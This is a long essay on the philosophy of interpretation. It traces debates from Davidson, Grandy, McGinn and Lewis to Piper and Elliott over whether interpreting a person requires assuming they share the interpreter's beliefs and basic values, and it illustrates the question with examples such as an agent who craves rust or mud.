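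Siantonas separates two reasons Davidson gave for thinking that interpretation requires this assumption. One is that we have no grounds for treating something as having beliefs if it shows no tendency to get things right. The other is that each belief depends on related beliefs. If somebody says there is milk in the fridge but doesn't believe that fridges are cold or that there is one in the house, it is doubtful whether he is talking about milk and a fridge.

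Davidson carried the second reason far enough to question, in 1975, whether the ancients really believed that the earth was flat, since they lacked so many of our beliefs about it, such as that it is one of several cool bodies circling a hot star. Siantonas replies that Aristotle named and argued against people who believed the earth was flat, so it is uncharitable to Aristotle to say that nobody believed it. Gibson objects that the example shows at most that we are *unsure* what the ancients believed. We are also unsure whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but that doesn't make the answer indeterminate. These replies leave Davidson with the more modest point that a person needs some true beliefs about a thing to be wrong about it, but it doesn't follow that most of that person's beliefs must be true.

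### Consistency and truth

Davidson gave the two halves of charity separate names, calling the demand for consistency *coherence* and the demand for truth *correspondence*.

An agent can meet the demand for consistency without meeting the demand for truth, or the reverse. The man who thinks that the tap is contaminated, the labelled bottle is a decoy and his daughter is immortal may have beliefs that fit together perfectly but are mostly false. Someone else may know every street in his town but think, through some muddle, that the station is both north and south of the river. Most of his beliefs are true, but two contradict each other.

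Ramsey and his successors assumed only consistency, which isn't enough to interpret Kurt. He could think, every time it rains, that the sun is shining, and never contradict himself. Davidson therefore needed the demand for truth, or something else that would serve the same purpose.

Davidson never required an agent to be perfectly truthful or consistent. As Gibson reads him, the interpreter should prefer the interpretation that makes the agent most truthful and consistent, but if even that one falls below some minimum, she has found no agent to interpret. Davidson didn't say where the minimum lies or how much truth would make up for a given amount of inconsistency, and he was unsure how definite such rules could be. Glock complains that charity is empty without such rules.

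### The man with the martini glass

Richard Grandy thought counting truths was the wrong idea. In "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973), he gives the example of Paul, who has just arrived at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." A man who is not a philosopher is standing in plain view, drinking water from a martini glass. The only man at the party who does have a martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden, where Paul can't see him.

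An interpreter who wanted Paul to be right would take his belief to be about the man in the garden. But Paul has never seen or heard of that man. He saw a martini glass and assumed it held a martini. Grandy says it is better to attribute to Paul "an explicable falsehood than a mysterious truth".

Paul's *sentence* may be true of the man in the garden, whatever Paul has in mind, but the interpreter also has to say what Paul believes. Paul's behaviour will show which answer is more useful. If he wants to meet a philosopher, he will walk up to the man drinking water.

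Grandy held that we translate people in order to explain and predict what they do. He thought we do this by using ourselves as a model and asking what we would do if we had the beliefs and desires in question, rather than by working out somebody's whole set of beliefs and desires and applying decision theory. This works only if the other person's attitudes lead to one another and to action much as ours do. Grandy therefore proposed the *principle of humanity*, that the pattern of relations the interpreter attributes among a person's "beliefs, desires, and the world" should be "as similar to our own as possible".

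One of these relations explains the party example. People generally form beliefs about physical objects they have had some causal contact with, however indirect. Paul has had such contact with the man drinking water but not with the man in the garden. Other relations concern what is obvious to a particular person, which Grandy thought depended on that person's attention, expectations, instruments and past. For example, Paul's mistake about the drink would be less excusable if he had filled the glass himself.

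The principle also deals with the case of Charles and his muddled teacher. Charles got his beliefs from lessons about Caesar, so he is wrong about Caesar for a reason anybody can understand.

### A desire the interpreter does not share

Grandy's principle is an assumption of shared structure because it concerns how attitudes are connected, not what they are about. Paul and his interpreter can disagree about who is a philosopher, as long as Paul formed his beliefs from what he saw and heard in the way she would have. Grandy's example involves only a false belief, but his principle also covers desires and should work much the same way for them.

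Suppose an interpreter wonders whether Vera wants rust. The fact that he doesn't want any himself is no evidence that she doesn't. He asks whether her desire would be connected to the rest of her life as his own desires are to his. If she goes where she thinks there is rust, is pleased when she gets a bucketful and sulks when somebody cleans the gate, the connections are familiar and only the object is strange. He should also ask where the desire came from. If she spent happy childhood summers in her grandfather's scrapyard, he can see how she might have come to love rust. If nothing in her life bears on it, the desire looks as mysterious as a belief about the man in the garden, and he has some reason to look for another interpretation, such as that she wants the rust in order to sell it.

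How much this allows depends on how the interpreter describes the pattern. He could describe one of our relations as "people who go without water come to want water", or as "people who go without something they need come to want it". An agent who needs ammonia and craves it when it runs short fits the second description but not the first. If the interpreter describes every relation as specifically as the first, he will require the agent to want what we want, and humanity will become the overlap requirement. Grandy's formula doesn't specify how general the descriptions should be. But his reason for it favours general ones, because an interpreter can predict what a creature short of ammonia will do by imagining being short of water.

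Glock raises a different difficulty. To ask what we would believe or want in somebody's position, we have to know his position, which seems to include his other beliefs and desires. Gibson answers that the interpreter can compare whole interpretations of the agent, each with a full set of beliefs and desires, without first finding out which beliefs and desires he has. The interpreter looks for the one that connects them to one another and to his surroundings in the most familiar way.

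Davidson conceded much of Grandy's point. In 1973 he already allowed for "intelligible error", and he later agreed that charity should make a speaker as intelligible as possible, rather than make his beliefs as much like the interpreter's as possible. Gibson argues that a difference remains, because the relations that mattered to Davidson were those that good reasoning requires, whereas Grandy's could include our bad habits. Suppose a man sees a fair coin land heads five times and bets heavily on tails. Many people in his position would think tails is due, so Grandy's principle lets the interpreter readily attribute that thought to him. On Gibson's reading of Davidson, she should count the fallacy against that interpretation and prefer one on which he has some evidence about the coin, if one is available. Grandy's version seems closer to how people understand one another.

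### McGinn's objection

Colin McGinn argued against charity in two papers, "Charity, Interpretation, and Belief" (1977) and "Radical Interpretation and Epistemology" (1986). He held that an interpreter doesn't need it for *relational* beliefs, which are about a particular thing however the believer conceives of it, or for *notional* beliefs, which depend on the concepts the believer uses. The party example makes the claim about relational beliefs plausible. Paul's belief is about the man drinking water because Paul is looking at him, and it would still be about him if Paul were also wrong about the man's name, age and shoes.

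For notional beliefs, McGinn's argument against Davidson appealed to scepticism. If Davidson is right, no interpreter could find an agent mostly wrong, so anyone who has beliefs could conclude that most of them are true. Worries about whether there is an external world, or whether other people have minds, could then not arise. McGinn found this absurd, since they obviously do.

The best reply is that Davidson accepted the consequence and thought it a merit. In "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" he used his account of interpretation to argue against scepticism. He can still allow doubts about any particular belief, and say that the sceptic's only mistake is to doubt nearly all of them at once. People do worry that nearly all their beliefs are false, but that worry may be confused.

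The dispute then depends on cases such as a brain in a vat, whose keepers feed it experiences like those of ordinary life. Siantonas thinks the most natural interpretation is that the brain has many beliefs about an external world and that many of them are wrong, which favours McGinn. A defender of Davidson could reply that when the brain thinks "it is raining", its thought is about whatever in the machine produces the experience, and is usually true. The case is too strange to settle the dispute, but the reply shows that causal contact, which counted against charity in the party example, can also be used to support it.

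McGinn also proposed replacing charity with a method in which the interpreter attributes perceptual experiences first and works out beliefs and meanings afterwards. The interpreter sees Kurt looking out at the rain and concludes that he has an experience of rain. This avoids assuming that his beliefs are true. But his experience determines what he believes only if he tends to believe what he seems to see. The interpreter therefore has to assume that experience leads to belief in Kurt much as it does in her, which is an assumption about structure of the kind Grandy recommended.

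### Whether charity is optional

Philosophers still argue about charity, and *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Principle of Charity* (Sultanescu, Abreu and Belleri, 2025) opens an issue of the journal *Topoi* devoted to it. Davidson came to regret the name, and told Ernie Lepore in an interview that it was a misnomer, because the principle is a condition for understanding people at all and has nothing to do with being kind to them. He said an interpreter has to suppose that the other person shares a world with her and is logical, up to a point.

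Stanley Cavell, an American philosopher who drew on Wittgenstein, gives a reason to think the condition goes deeper than this. A child who has learned to talk about feeding a cat doesn't learn from a set of rules that she can also talk about feeding a parking meter. She picks it up because she and the people around her find the same things similar. Cavell thought speech depends on shared responses like this, and he included interests, feelings and a sense of humour among them. If he is right, an interpreter can't choose to do without this much agreement, because there would then be no common words to interpret.

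Sharing a word requires fairly little agreement, so Cavell's point supports the overlap requirement less than it might seem to, even though interests and feelings are close to desires. For Vera and her interpreter to share the word "rust", they must both notice the same reddish flakes and find them alike, but the interpreter may notice them only because he wants to get them off his car.

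## 1974 to 1994: Lewis's assumption of shared basic values

Quine's and Grandy's examples concern what other people believe. David Lewis proposed a rule that explicitly covers what they want as well. The rule comes close to the overlap requirement because the interpreter must credit other people with roughly her own basic values.

### The problem of Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system. We know how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what his particles are doing and have done, and what would have happened to them in other circumstances. Starting with no knowledge of his mind, we must work out from these facts what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean.

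Lewis used the story to ask what makes it true that Karl wants something, not how someone could find out what he wants. He assumed that the physical facts settle what Karl wants, to the extent that anything does. On this assumption, two physically identical Karls could not want different things.

Lewis thought that the principles connecting the two kinds of fact come from the common-sense theory of persons that everybody already uses. This theory defines belief and desire, since Karl's beliefs and desires are whatever attitudes make the theory roughly true of him. It also includes the claim that nearly all human beings have such attitudes.

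Four of Lewis's six principles involve language. *Truthfulness* gives Karl the attitudes of someone who takes part in an honest practice of speech, so if "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, he wants to avoid shouting it when there is none. *Generativity* requires the meanings of his sentences to follow from a finite and preferably simple set of rules. Under *Manifestation*, his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say, and under the *Triangle Principle*, his attitudes are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

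The other two, Rationalization and Charity, concern Karl's attitudes directly, and Lewis preferred to apply them first. At this stage we would treat Karl's speech as more behaviour to explain, and work out its meaning afterwards. This order makes us rely heavily on assumptions about desire, because we can't yet understand Karl if he tells us what he wants.

The *Rationalization Principle* is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, his beliefs and desires should make it a good thing for his arm to go up then. In terms of decision theory, his behaviour should have at least as much expected utility as any alternative. Lewis used "behaviour" to mean bodily movements, since saying that Karl signed a cheque already implies something about his intentions.

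All three men who drank from the glass had good reason to drink, so we can't use rationalization to choose between them. The *Principle of Charity* is meant to help. Under this principle, we take Karl to believe and desire what he ought to, which in our opinion is what we believe and desire, or perhaps what we would have believed and desired in his place.

### The same values, different desires

A crude version of Charity would give Karl our own beliefs and desires wherever the other principles allowed. Lewis thought it more charitable to allow for the life Karl has led. His improved version has two parts:

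- There is a common inductive method, a way of getting from evidence to beliefs, that would lead to roughly our beliefs given our evidence and to roughly Karl's beliefs given his.
- There is a common system of basic values that would lead to roughly our desires given our beliefs and to roughly Karl's desires given his.

Suppose Karl walks five miles every morning to drink from a spring that smells of rotten eggs. His grandmother drank from it daily and lived to ninety-seven, and everyone he trusts has told him that it prevents gout. For him and for us, avoiding gout has a utility of 10, and the walk and the taste together have a utility of −2. If he gives the water a 0.9 probability of working, drinking it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 for him. If we give it a probability of 0.02, the expected utility for us is 0.02 × 10 − 2 = −1.8. So he wants the water and we don't, even though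 we share the same basic values. We would probably believe what he does if we had grown up in his village.

The same approach can make sense of a man who wants poison. If he has a painful illness and thinks he will never recover, he may want to die to stop the pain, as we might. Vera is harder to explain this way because she wants rust for its own sake. An interpreter following Lewis would look for a belief that connects the rust to something the interpreter also values, such as that rust keeps away disease.

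But Lewis said only that the common values should yield *approximately* our desires and Karl's. He thought training can change a person's basic values as well as his beliefs. Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel, for instance. Lewis said that if common sense told us exactly what training does, we could build its effects into the principle, and if not, we should apply it loosely.

A principle with those effects built in would require only that Karl's basic values be the ones we would have had after his training, and no longer that they be close to ours. If his training was strange enough, they might be nothing like ours. For example, if growing up in a scrapyard would have made us love rust, the principle would allow Vera, who grew up in one, to love it. Charity would then be an assumption about how people acquire their values, much like Grandy's principle of humanity.

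### Karl and the starving children

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis reorganised his principles into two groups. *Principles of fit* match attitudes to their usual causes and effects. A state counts as an intention to raise one's hand only if it typically makes the hand go up, and a state is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round if round things in front of the eyes typically cause it. These principles also cover what Karl would do if he had other evidence. In Elliott's example, Karl may fear clowns even if he never meets one, because he is disposed to run from red noses and silly shoes.

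Lewis argued that fit isn't enough, because an interpreter can swap possible worlds that Karl could never tell apart without losing fit. Suppose Karl gives money to a charity that feeds children abroad, and gets letters saying they are doing well. In one world the letters are honest. In another, the managers keep the money, forge the letters and let the children starve, and nobody ever tells Karl. His evidence and behaviour are the same in both. Here are two interpretations of him, again with invented numbers.

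| Interpretation | Degree of belief that the children eat | Utility if they eat | Degree of belief that they starve | Utility if they starve | Expected utility of giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | −5 | 8.5 |
| Perverse | 0.1 | −5 | 0.9 | 10 | 8.5 |

If spending the money on himself is worth 5, Karl will give it away on either interpretation. On the second, he gives it away because he thinks the children are starving and hopes they are. An interpreter can't find out which interpretation is right by offering him a bet, because the bookmaker would need evidence to pay out, and Karl has the same evidence in both worlds. The Bolker-Jeffrey theorem takes the order of an agent's preferences as given, but this swap reverses Karl's preference between the children eating and the children starving.

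The perverse interpretation has to be fairly elaborate. Suppose Karl would be horrified if a journalist exposed the managers, and would then give his money to another charity. The interpretation has to fit this reaction too, so it must be that he wants the children to starve if he will never find out and to eat otherwise, rather than that he simply wants them to starve.

To exclude such interpretations, Lewis added *principles of humanity*, a name he took from Grandy. They favour attitudes we would consider reasonable for somebody who had lived Karl's life. Elliott distinguishes three kinds. The first limits basic desires and counts against hoping that children starve. The second limits what people find plausible before they have evidence and counts against assuming that honest-looking letters are forged. The third limits the *contents* of attitudes, or what they are about, and counts against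 wanting anything as convoluted as "starvation if I never find out and food otherwise".

### Long life and the Monday exception

Lewis gives an example of a convoluted desire. Karl wears a seat belt and takes his pills, so he seems to have a basic desire for a long life. But he might instead have a basic desire for a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks. If he was born on a Tuesday and knows it, both desires give him the same reasons to take his pills.

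An interpreter might ask what Karl would do if his mother told him he was born on a Monday. If he had the second desire, he would start counting weeks, and might refuse a pill that would keep him alive for 4,001 weeks instead of 4,000. If he would carry on as before, the second desire doesn't fit. But the interpreter can make it fit by limiting the exception to people who were born on a Monday and never find out. Karl is nearly certain he isn't one of them, and he still wouldn't be one if he learned that he was born on a Monday. The exception would therefore make almost no difference to what he did.

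Lewis concluded that the difference must lie in what the two desires are for. Some properties are more *natural* than others, roughly meaning that the things that have them are more alike in themselves. Having a certain electric charge is perfectly natural. Being green is less natural, but much more natural than being *grue*. Something is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Long lives resemble one another in an obvious way, but the Monday desire groups a woman born on a Tuesday who dies at ninety with a baby born on a Monday who dies at two weeks. If two interpretations fit equally well, the one with more natural contents is correct, other things equal, so Karl wants a long life.

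Dreier's reply to Broome also needed a limit of this kind, but it left the interpreter to rely on his own sense of simplicity. Lewis took naturalness to be an objective feature of properties that doesn't depend on who is interpreting or what anybody notices. He also held that being natural is part of what makes something the content of a desire, so people could not have turned out to want mostly unnatural things. On his view, it is therefore not a psychological discovery that people want fairly natural things.

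The presumption can still be overridden. Lewis discussed *quaddition*, a rule Saul Kripke invented that agrees with addition for small numbers but gives 5 for large ones. A person doing sums intends to add, unless something favours the other interpretation. But if somebody decided to tease philosophers by quadding from tomorrow, they could intend to quadd. By the same reasoning, Karl could have the Monday desire if he announced it and then began counting weeks when he learned his birthday.

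A preference for natural contents doesn't make Karl's desires resemble ours. Rust is iron oxide, so it is not an especially unnatural thing to want, and "the children starve" is about as natural as "the children eat". Only the limit on basic desires favours agents who want what we want, and it may matter less once the other limits are in place. It does still seem to matter when we compare a Karl who wants the children to eat with a Karl who wants only good evidence that they are eating. The second Karl gives both worlds in the table a utility of 8.5. He acts exactly like the first, and even turns down comforting letters from a charity he knows is a sham, because they aren't good evidence. His beliefs are just as reasonable, and his desire is a little more complicated than the first Karl's but nothing like the Monday desire. Most people would still say that Karl cares about the children, probably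 because they would care about the children too.

### Mud and radios

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe suggested that anyone who thinks it possible to want anything at all should try telling somebody, "I want a saucer of mud." The listener would presumably ask what for. If the speaker answered that they just wanted it, and saw nothing pleasant, useful or otherwise good about having it, Anscombe thought the word "want" would have lost its sense. She required only that there be something to say about what made the mud seem desirable, not that the listener want it too.

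Lewis took up the example in *Reduction of Mind* (1994), in a passage that Elliott quotes. Lewis wrote that common sense sets "presumptive limits" to basic desires, and that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible".

If the limits are only presumptive, Lewis can't have meant that craving mud is impossible, but he meant more than that it is improbable. It is improbable that Karl collects thimbles, yet a survey could show that thimble collectors are more common than we thought. The presumption against craving mud, by contrast, helps determine who craves mud, so a surveyor would have to apply it before counting anyone.

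Suppose Karl crosses town for mud, turns down money for it and keeps it on a shelf. The interpreter first considers whether he wants it for some further purpose. If he thinks it cures his rash, he should lose interest when the rash clears up or a doctor convinces him that mud is useless. If it is a joke, he should eventually tell someone. When every such explanation fails, a craving for mud fits what he does. On Elliott's reading, fit comes first and the principles of humanity are used mainly to break ties, so Karl does crave mud, and "unintelligible" describes our trouble seeing why.

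In "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993), Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't do it for company, or to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn argued that this state would give him no reason to turn radios on, and concluded that a desire can't make an action rational if it is merely a disposition to act.

We must first ask, on Lewis's account, whether this man wants the radios on at all. An interpreter can satisfy Rationalization by assigning a high utility to "that radio is on", but the presumption about basic desires counts against that assignment. She could also say that his reaching for the switch is something like a reflex. In 1974 Lewis mentioned the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a case where no interpretation satisfies every principle and several compromises may do equally well. If so, what the thief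 wants is indeterminate, and the same could be true of the man with the radios.

He would more plausibly have a desire if he also bought batteries for strangers' radios, lay awake thinking about the silent radio upstairs and felt pleased when he got it going. He would then be more like Vera, who goes out of her way for rust, but the desire would be no more like ours.

### Karl's kind

Lewis later decided that he had paid too much attention to Karl and too little to other people. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain state of the calculator's circuits counts as having a particular number in register 17 because of what that state does in 58Cs generally. A defective 58C in that state still has the number in register 17, even though the state may do something else in that calculator.

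Lewis had already applied this idea to people in "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980). The paper describes a madman whose pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and who has no wish to get rid of it. He still counts as being in pain because he is in the state that plays the role of pain in most human beings. Likewise, Karl might desire fame even though nothing he does suggests it, if he is in the state that is a desire for fame in people generally.

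An interpreter should therefore look for the scheme that does best across Karl's whole kind, including people who might have existed. Whatever that scheme implies about Karl is true, even if it makes poor sense of him. This allows individuals to have very unusual desires. If the best scheme for human beings assigns a craving for mud to one of Karl's brain states, then he craves mud, even if that falls outside the usual limits on basic desires.

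But Lewis insisted that exceptions can't be too common. If most human beings were in that state, a scheme that counted it as a craving for mud would break the presumption most of the time, and some other scheme might well do better. So on his account, one person can have bizarre basic desires much more easily than everybody can.

The Martian in the same paper is physically quite unlike us. He feels pain when cavities in his feet fill with fluid, but his pain affects him as ours affects us. The example shows that a mind organised like ours could be made of different stuff, but leaves open whether it could have different basic desires. Elliott takes the "we" in Lewis's Charity to mean human beings, and says Lewis would doubtless have allowed that Martians could want other things. If Elliott is right, Lewis didn't think an agent must share our values to have desires at all.

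It's then puzzling why Karl's desires should depend on ours. If fit, reasonable belief and natural contents are enough to settle what a Martian wants, they should be enough for Karl too. If they aren't enough, the interpreter needs a list of typical Martian values, which she can't get from her own values.

### Whose values?

In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, the philosopher Adrian Piper doubts that even human beings share basic values. She finds it far from obvious that Charity holds between people in neighbouring voting districts, let alone between cultures. To her, it seems to hold mainly in small, insulated communities, where people don't need a rule against discussing politics, religion or sex to appear to understand each other.

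Lewis could reply that people often disagree about politics because they have different beliefs. Two neighbours might both want everyone to have a home but disagree about whether rent control would help. But not every disagreement comes from different beliefs. Piper also argues that if we describe the common values loosely enough to cover everybody, there is no point in stating the principle.

This seems too strong, because even a loose assumption such as "people mostly want food, company and freedom from pain" counts against interpreting someone as craving mud. But it does little to help us choose between more ordinary interpretations. Suppose Karl fasts for a month each year. He may think that fasting will bring him health or a reward in heaven, or he may value obedience to God for its own sake. An interpreter who doesn't value obedience will lean towards one of the first two explanations,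 and may mistake a difference in values for a factual error on Karl's part. Piper objects to this because the comforting thought that Karl is basically like us keeps us from seeing how he differs.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007), objected that charity leads interpreters to different interpretations because interpreters also differ from one another. An ascetic and a hedonist might both see Karl spend the winter in an unheated hut. The ascetic may conclude that he values hardship, and the hedonist that he wants peace and quiet and puts up with the cold.

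Lewis had already considered the complaint that Charity relies only on our opinion of what Karl ought to want. "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" he replied. That is a fair answer for somebody trying to find out about Karl, who has only her own standards to use. But Lewis was asking what makes it true that Karl wants one thing and not another. His reply doesn't help with that question, because what Karl wants in his hut surely doesn't depend on whether an ascetic or a hedonist is watching.

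Lewis's later theory gives him a better answer. The limits on basic desires come from the common-sense theory of persons, which the ascetic and the hedonist share, rather than from what either of them enjoys. If the common-sense theory allows people to want hardship and to want quiet, neither explanation has an advantage until the two of them learn more about Karl.

The answer requires a single common-sense theory. Piper cites the Tabwa, an African people to whom, she says, the orthodox Western conception of desire is unintelligible. That may not matter much. Elliott compares Lewis's theory to our grasp of grammar, and people can follow rules of grammar that they can't state. It would matter more if two communities drew the limits in different places. Lewis could say that each community's theory defines its own word, so one community attributes desires to Karl and the other attributes something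 slightly different. They wouldn't be contradicting each other, but there would be no further fact about which community had understood Karl. Robert Williams later tried to avoid this dependence by appealing to the reasons an agent really has.

### Near-enough rationality

Elliott thinks critics such as Eriksson and Hájek often attack a theory Lewis didn't hold, on which Karl's real attitudes are those that would make him as rational as possible. Lewis wrote in 1994 that human rationality is very imperfect and that ordinary people know it. Elliott therefore distinguishes the ideal standards we would like to meet from *near-enough* standards, which people can meet while making plenty of mistakes. He argues that only the near-enough standards help define belief and desire. An interpreter can therefore say that the gambler who bets on tails after five heads thinks tails is due, as she could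 on Grandy's principle.

This also answers another of Piper's objections, that neurosis, weakness of will and impulsive behaviour show Rationalization to be false of most people. She expects defenders to weaken the principle and warns that this will leave it nearly empty. Rationalization is easy to satisfy on its own. Williams describes an agent who is always certain that the only thing she can do is what she then does, so any behaviour maximises her expected utility. But Elliott points out that nobody with reasonable starting beliefs and an ordinary life would come to believe this, so the other principles exclude it.

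Elliott's defence allows for mistakes, but it doesn't settle which interpretation to choose when one makes an agent's beliefs more reasonable and another makes her values more familiar. Suppose Vera would go on wanting rust whatever anybody told her about it. She might have reasonable beliefs and an odd basic desire, wanting rust for its own sake. Or she might have a familiar desire, to please God, and an unshakeable but unsupported belief that collecting rust pleases him in a way nobody could ever detect. The two interpretations fit her behaviour equally well.

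Lewis gave no rule for weighing one oddity against the other. In 1974 he said that if someone proved that two different interpretations could both satisfy every principle perfectly, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles. But neither interpretation of Vera satisfies every principle perfectly. If they are equally good compromises, by his account it is indeterminate whether she loves rust or God.

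## 1980 to 2020: Davidson's argument that desires must largely agree

Lewis's interpreter presumes that Karl has roughly ordinary human values, but she can drop this presumption if the other evidence is strong enough, and she may not need it for a Martian. Donald Davidson made the stronger claim that creatures with thoughts and speech "necessarily share their leading values with us". If he is right, no such creature could have desires entirely unlike ours.

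In essays from 1980 to 1995, collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson argued that desires must largely agree. His argument builds on what he called his unified theory, a procedure for working out what an agent believes, what she wants and what her words mean, all at once.

### Interpreting Vera without her language

Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires before his language. Davidson doubted that anybody could make much progress this way, because we usually find out exactly what somebody wants by understanding what she says. He therefore looked for evidence that an interpreter could collect before knowing a speaker's beliefs, desires or language.

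Davidson settled on preferences between sentences as the interpreter's basic evidence. Suppose Vera speaks a language her interpreter has never heard. He may be able to tell that she would rather have one sentence be true than another without knowing what either means. He then has to separate three things that determine her preference: what the sentences mean to her, how much she wants the things they describe, and how likely she thinks those things are.

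An interpreter who shares no language with the speaker can't offer gambles to her the way Ramsey's interpreter did. Davidson therefore took Jeffrey's ranking of propositions by how welcome they would be as news and applied it to sentences.

To use it, the interpreter first has to identify Vera's words for "not", "and" and "or". In Jeffrey's theory, a tautology such as "it will rain or it won't" has a desirability of 0. If Vera would welcome the news that it will rain, she can't also welcome the news that it won't. A sentence and its negation therefore never rank on the same side of a tautology.

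Suppose Vera has a word, "blick", that joins two sentences, and the interpreter guesses that it means "not both". If he is right, "s blick s" means that s is false. He can also build a tautology, "X blick (X blick X)", from any sentence X without knowing what X means. It means that X and its negation are not both true. He then checks whether Vera ever ranks s and "s blick s" both above this tautology or both below it. Davidson argued that if she never does, and if "blick" is a truth-functional connective, it must mean "not both", provided that Vera isn't indifferent between all sentences of the form "s blick s". Logicians call this connective the Sheffer stroke and can define "not", "and", "or" and the rest in terms of it.

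The interpreter can now measure Vera's beliefs. Since "s or not s" has a desirability of 0, Jeffrey's rule implies that P(s) × Des(s) + P(not s) × Des(not s) = 0, and therefore that

P(s) = 1 / (1 − Des(s) / Des(not s)).

On the first interpretation of Vera as she waited for the post, news of rust had a desirability of 15. News of no rust had a desirability of −3.75, because it would leave her expecting either money or nothing. Her degree of belief in rust was therefore 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2.

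Davidson gives a less formal example. He might be equally pleased to learn that there will be no nuclear war tomorrow and that he will find a quarter in the street, but he would be far more upset to learn that there will be a war than that he won't find a quarter. Learning that there will be no war pleases him so little because he is already almost certain of it. An interpreter who knew only these preferences could conclude that he thinks peace is much more likely than finding the quarter.

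Jeffrey's theory doesn't fix the numbers uniquely, as the two interpretations of Vera's post showed. Davidson accepted this and compared it to the freedom an interpreter has in assigning meanings to a speaker's words.

Next, the interpreter works out what Vera's words mean. He uses patterns of inference to find words like "all" and "some", and to divide sentences into names and predicates. Then he looks for what makes Vera more or less confident in each sentence. If she becomes confident in "Gleep" when it rains nearby, and less so when she can't see well, he tries "It is raining" as a translation. If her confidence in "Gleep" also rises with her confidence in a sentence he has translated as "There is a patter on the roof", both translations gain support. He interprets more theoretical words by what she counts as evidence for applying them.

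The interpreter works out her desires last. If a sentence she very much wants to be true turns out to mean that a bucket of rust will arrive tomorrow, she wants the rust. Davidson wanted to show that interpretation could be done this way in principle, and what an interpreter would have to assume. He didn't think people actually learn to understand each other like this.

### Where an assumption about her desires comes in

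Until he assigns meanings, the interpreter seems to assume only that Vera's preferences are consistent. But he can't work out their direction from consistency alone. Suppose that whenever she prefers one sentence to another, he records the opposite preference. Every desirability changes sign, but the ratio in the formula stays the same, and so do her degrees of belief. The test for "blick" works equally well with the preferences reversed. He would still translate her language correctly, but he would conclude that she dreads rust and longs for money.

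Davidson thought that an interpreter who used the wrong test for preference would get nothing intelligible, but here the interpreter gets a perfectly consistent account of a different agent's preferences.

To find the right way round, he would do better to watch what Vera does than to assume that she wants what he wants. That assumption would work with most people, but with Vera it would lead him into the mistake he is trying to avoid. If she keeps making rust arrive when she could have made money arrive, she prefers rust. This inference assumes that people tend to bring about what they want, which is an assumption about how desire leads to action, not about what Vera desires.

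An assumption about Vera's desires can also enter at a second point, when the interpreter gives meanings to her sentences, and Davidson's argument concerns this one. In giving a meaning to a sentence that Vera wants to be true, the interpreter also decides what she wants. Suppose he is unsure whether such a sentence means that rust is coming or that flour is coming. If he should prefer interpretations on which Vera wants what he wants, and he wants flour, that counts in favour of "flour". In the 1980 essay, Davidson had the interpreter assume at this stage that Vera shares many of his *beliefs*, but Davidson did not add a similar assumption about her desires until 1984.

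### The argument for shared values

"Expressing Evaluations" (1984) contains the main argument, which one can set out as follows.

1. An interpreter has to work out an agent's beliefs, desires and meanings together, since evidence about any of them depends on assumptions about the others.
2. In the plainest cases, what a belief or desire is about depends on what causes it.
3. To find out what an agent's desires are about, the interpreter must therefore look for things that affect them both, and suppose that these make the agent want much the same as they make him want.
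4. So he will share many values with any agent he can interpret, and they can disagree only against this background.
5. A creature that nobody could interpret, even in principle, has no thoughts or desires.
6. So every creature with desires shares many of our values.

The fifth step depends on Davidson's interpretationism. Someone who thinks of a desire as a stored representation could accept the first four steps and still say that some creatures may have desires we will never understand.

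Davidson goes further in "The Objectivity of Values" (1995), arguing that people who knew all the relevant facts and fully understood one another would agree on their basic values. If two people really disagree about whether an act was brave, they must have the same act and the same concept in mind, so they must share some criteria for applying that concept. According to Davidson, these criteria determine who is right. He concludes that if ignorance or confusion can't explain an apparent disagreement, one person has misunderstood the other.

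He mentions that Darwin thought the people of Patagonia were simple brutes who spoke in grunts. In the 1880s, a missionary, Thomas Bridges, discovered that their language had a large vocabulary and a complex grammar. Darwin had mistaken his own failure to understand these people for a lack on their part. The case is a good warning against calling people unintelligible too soon, though it doesn't show that Bridges had to find that they shared his values.

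Davidson didn't say exactly how much agreement he thought necessary. He wrote of "leading" and "basic" values, and of enough agreement to make sense of the differences. In an essay on comparing different people's interests, he said the interpreter is pushed towards "agreement in preference", but allowed that other considerations often override this pressure. He also thought disagreements about general principles are usually harder to understand than disagreements about particular acts.

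Davidson also did not say clearly in what respect desires must agree. When he writes that the same objects cause similar desires in both people, he seems to mean that they want the same things. The phrase "agreement in preference" suggests that they rank things alike. In 1995 he writes of shared criteria and of the reasons people would have if they knew the facts, so there he seems to mean that they agree about why things are worth wanting.

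People can want the same thing without ranking it equally or wanting it for the same reason. Two doctors who both want their patient to live may rank her survival differently against her freedom from pain. Or they may rank everything alike, though one is concerned for her welfare and the other for his own reputation. Even "wanting the same thing" is ambiguous, as Lillehammer shows in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity* with the example of a plate of pickled eels. Harry and Andy might each want the eels for himself, or both might want Harry to have them. In the first case, their desires are similar but bring them into conflict over the plate.

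### What causes a desire

The second premise is fairly plausible for beliefs. Rain makes Vera believe that it is raining, so an interpreter who sees the rain has a good clue to what she believes. But Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, points out that desires don't usually correlate with their objects in this way. A belief is supposed to match the world, whereas a desire is for the world to change to match it. Someone in an office with no view may spend the afternoon wanting to be by the sea, and an interpreter who took the office as a guide to what she wanted would get it wrong.

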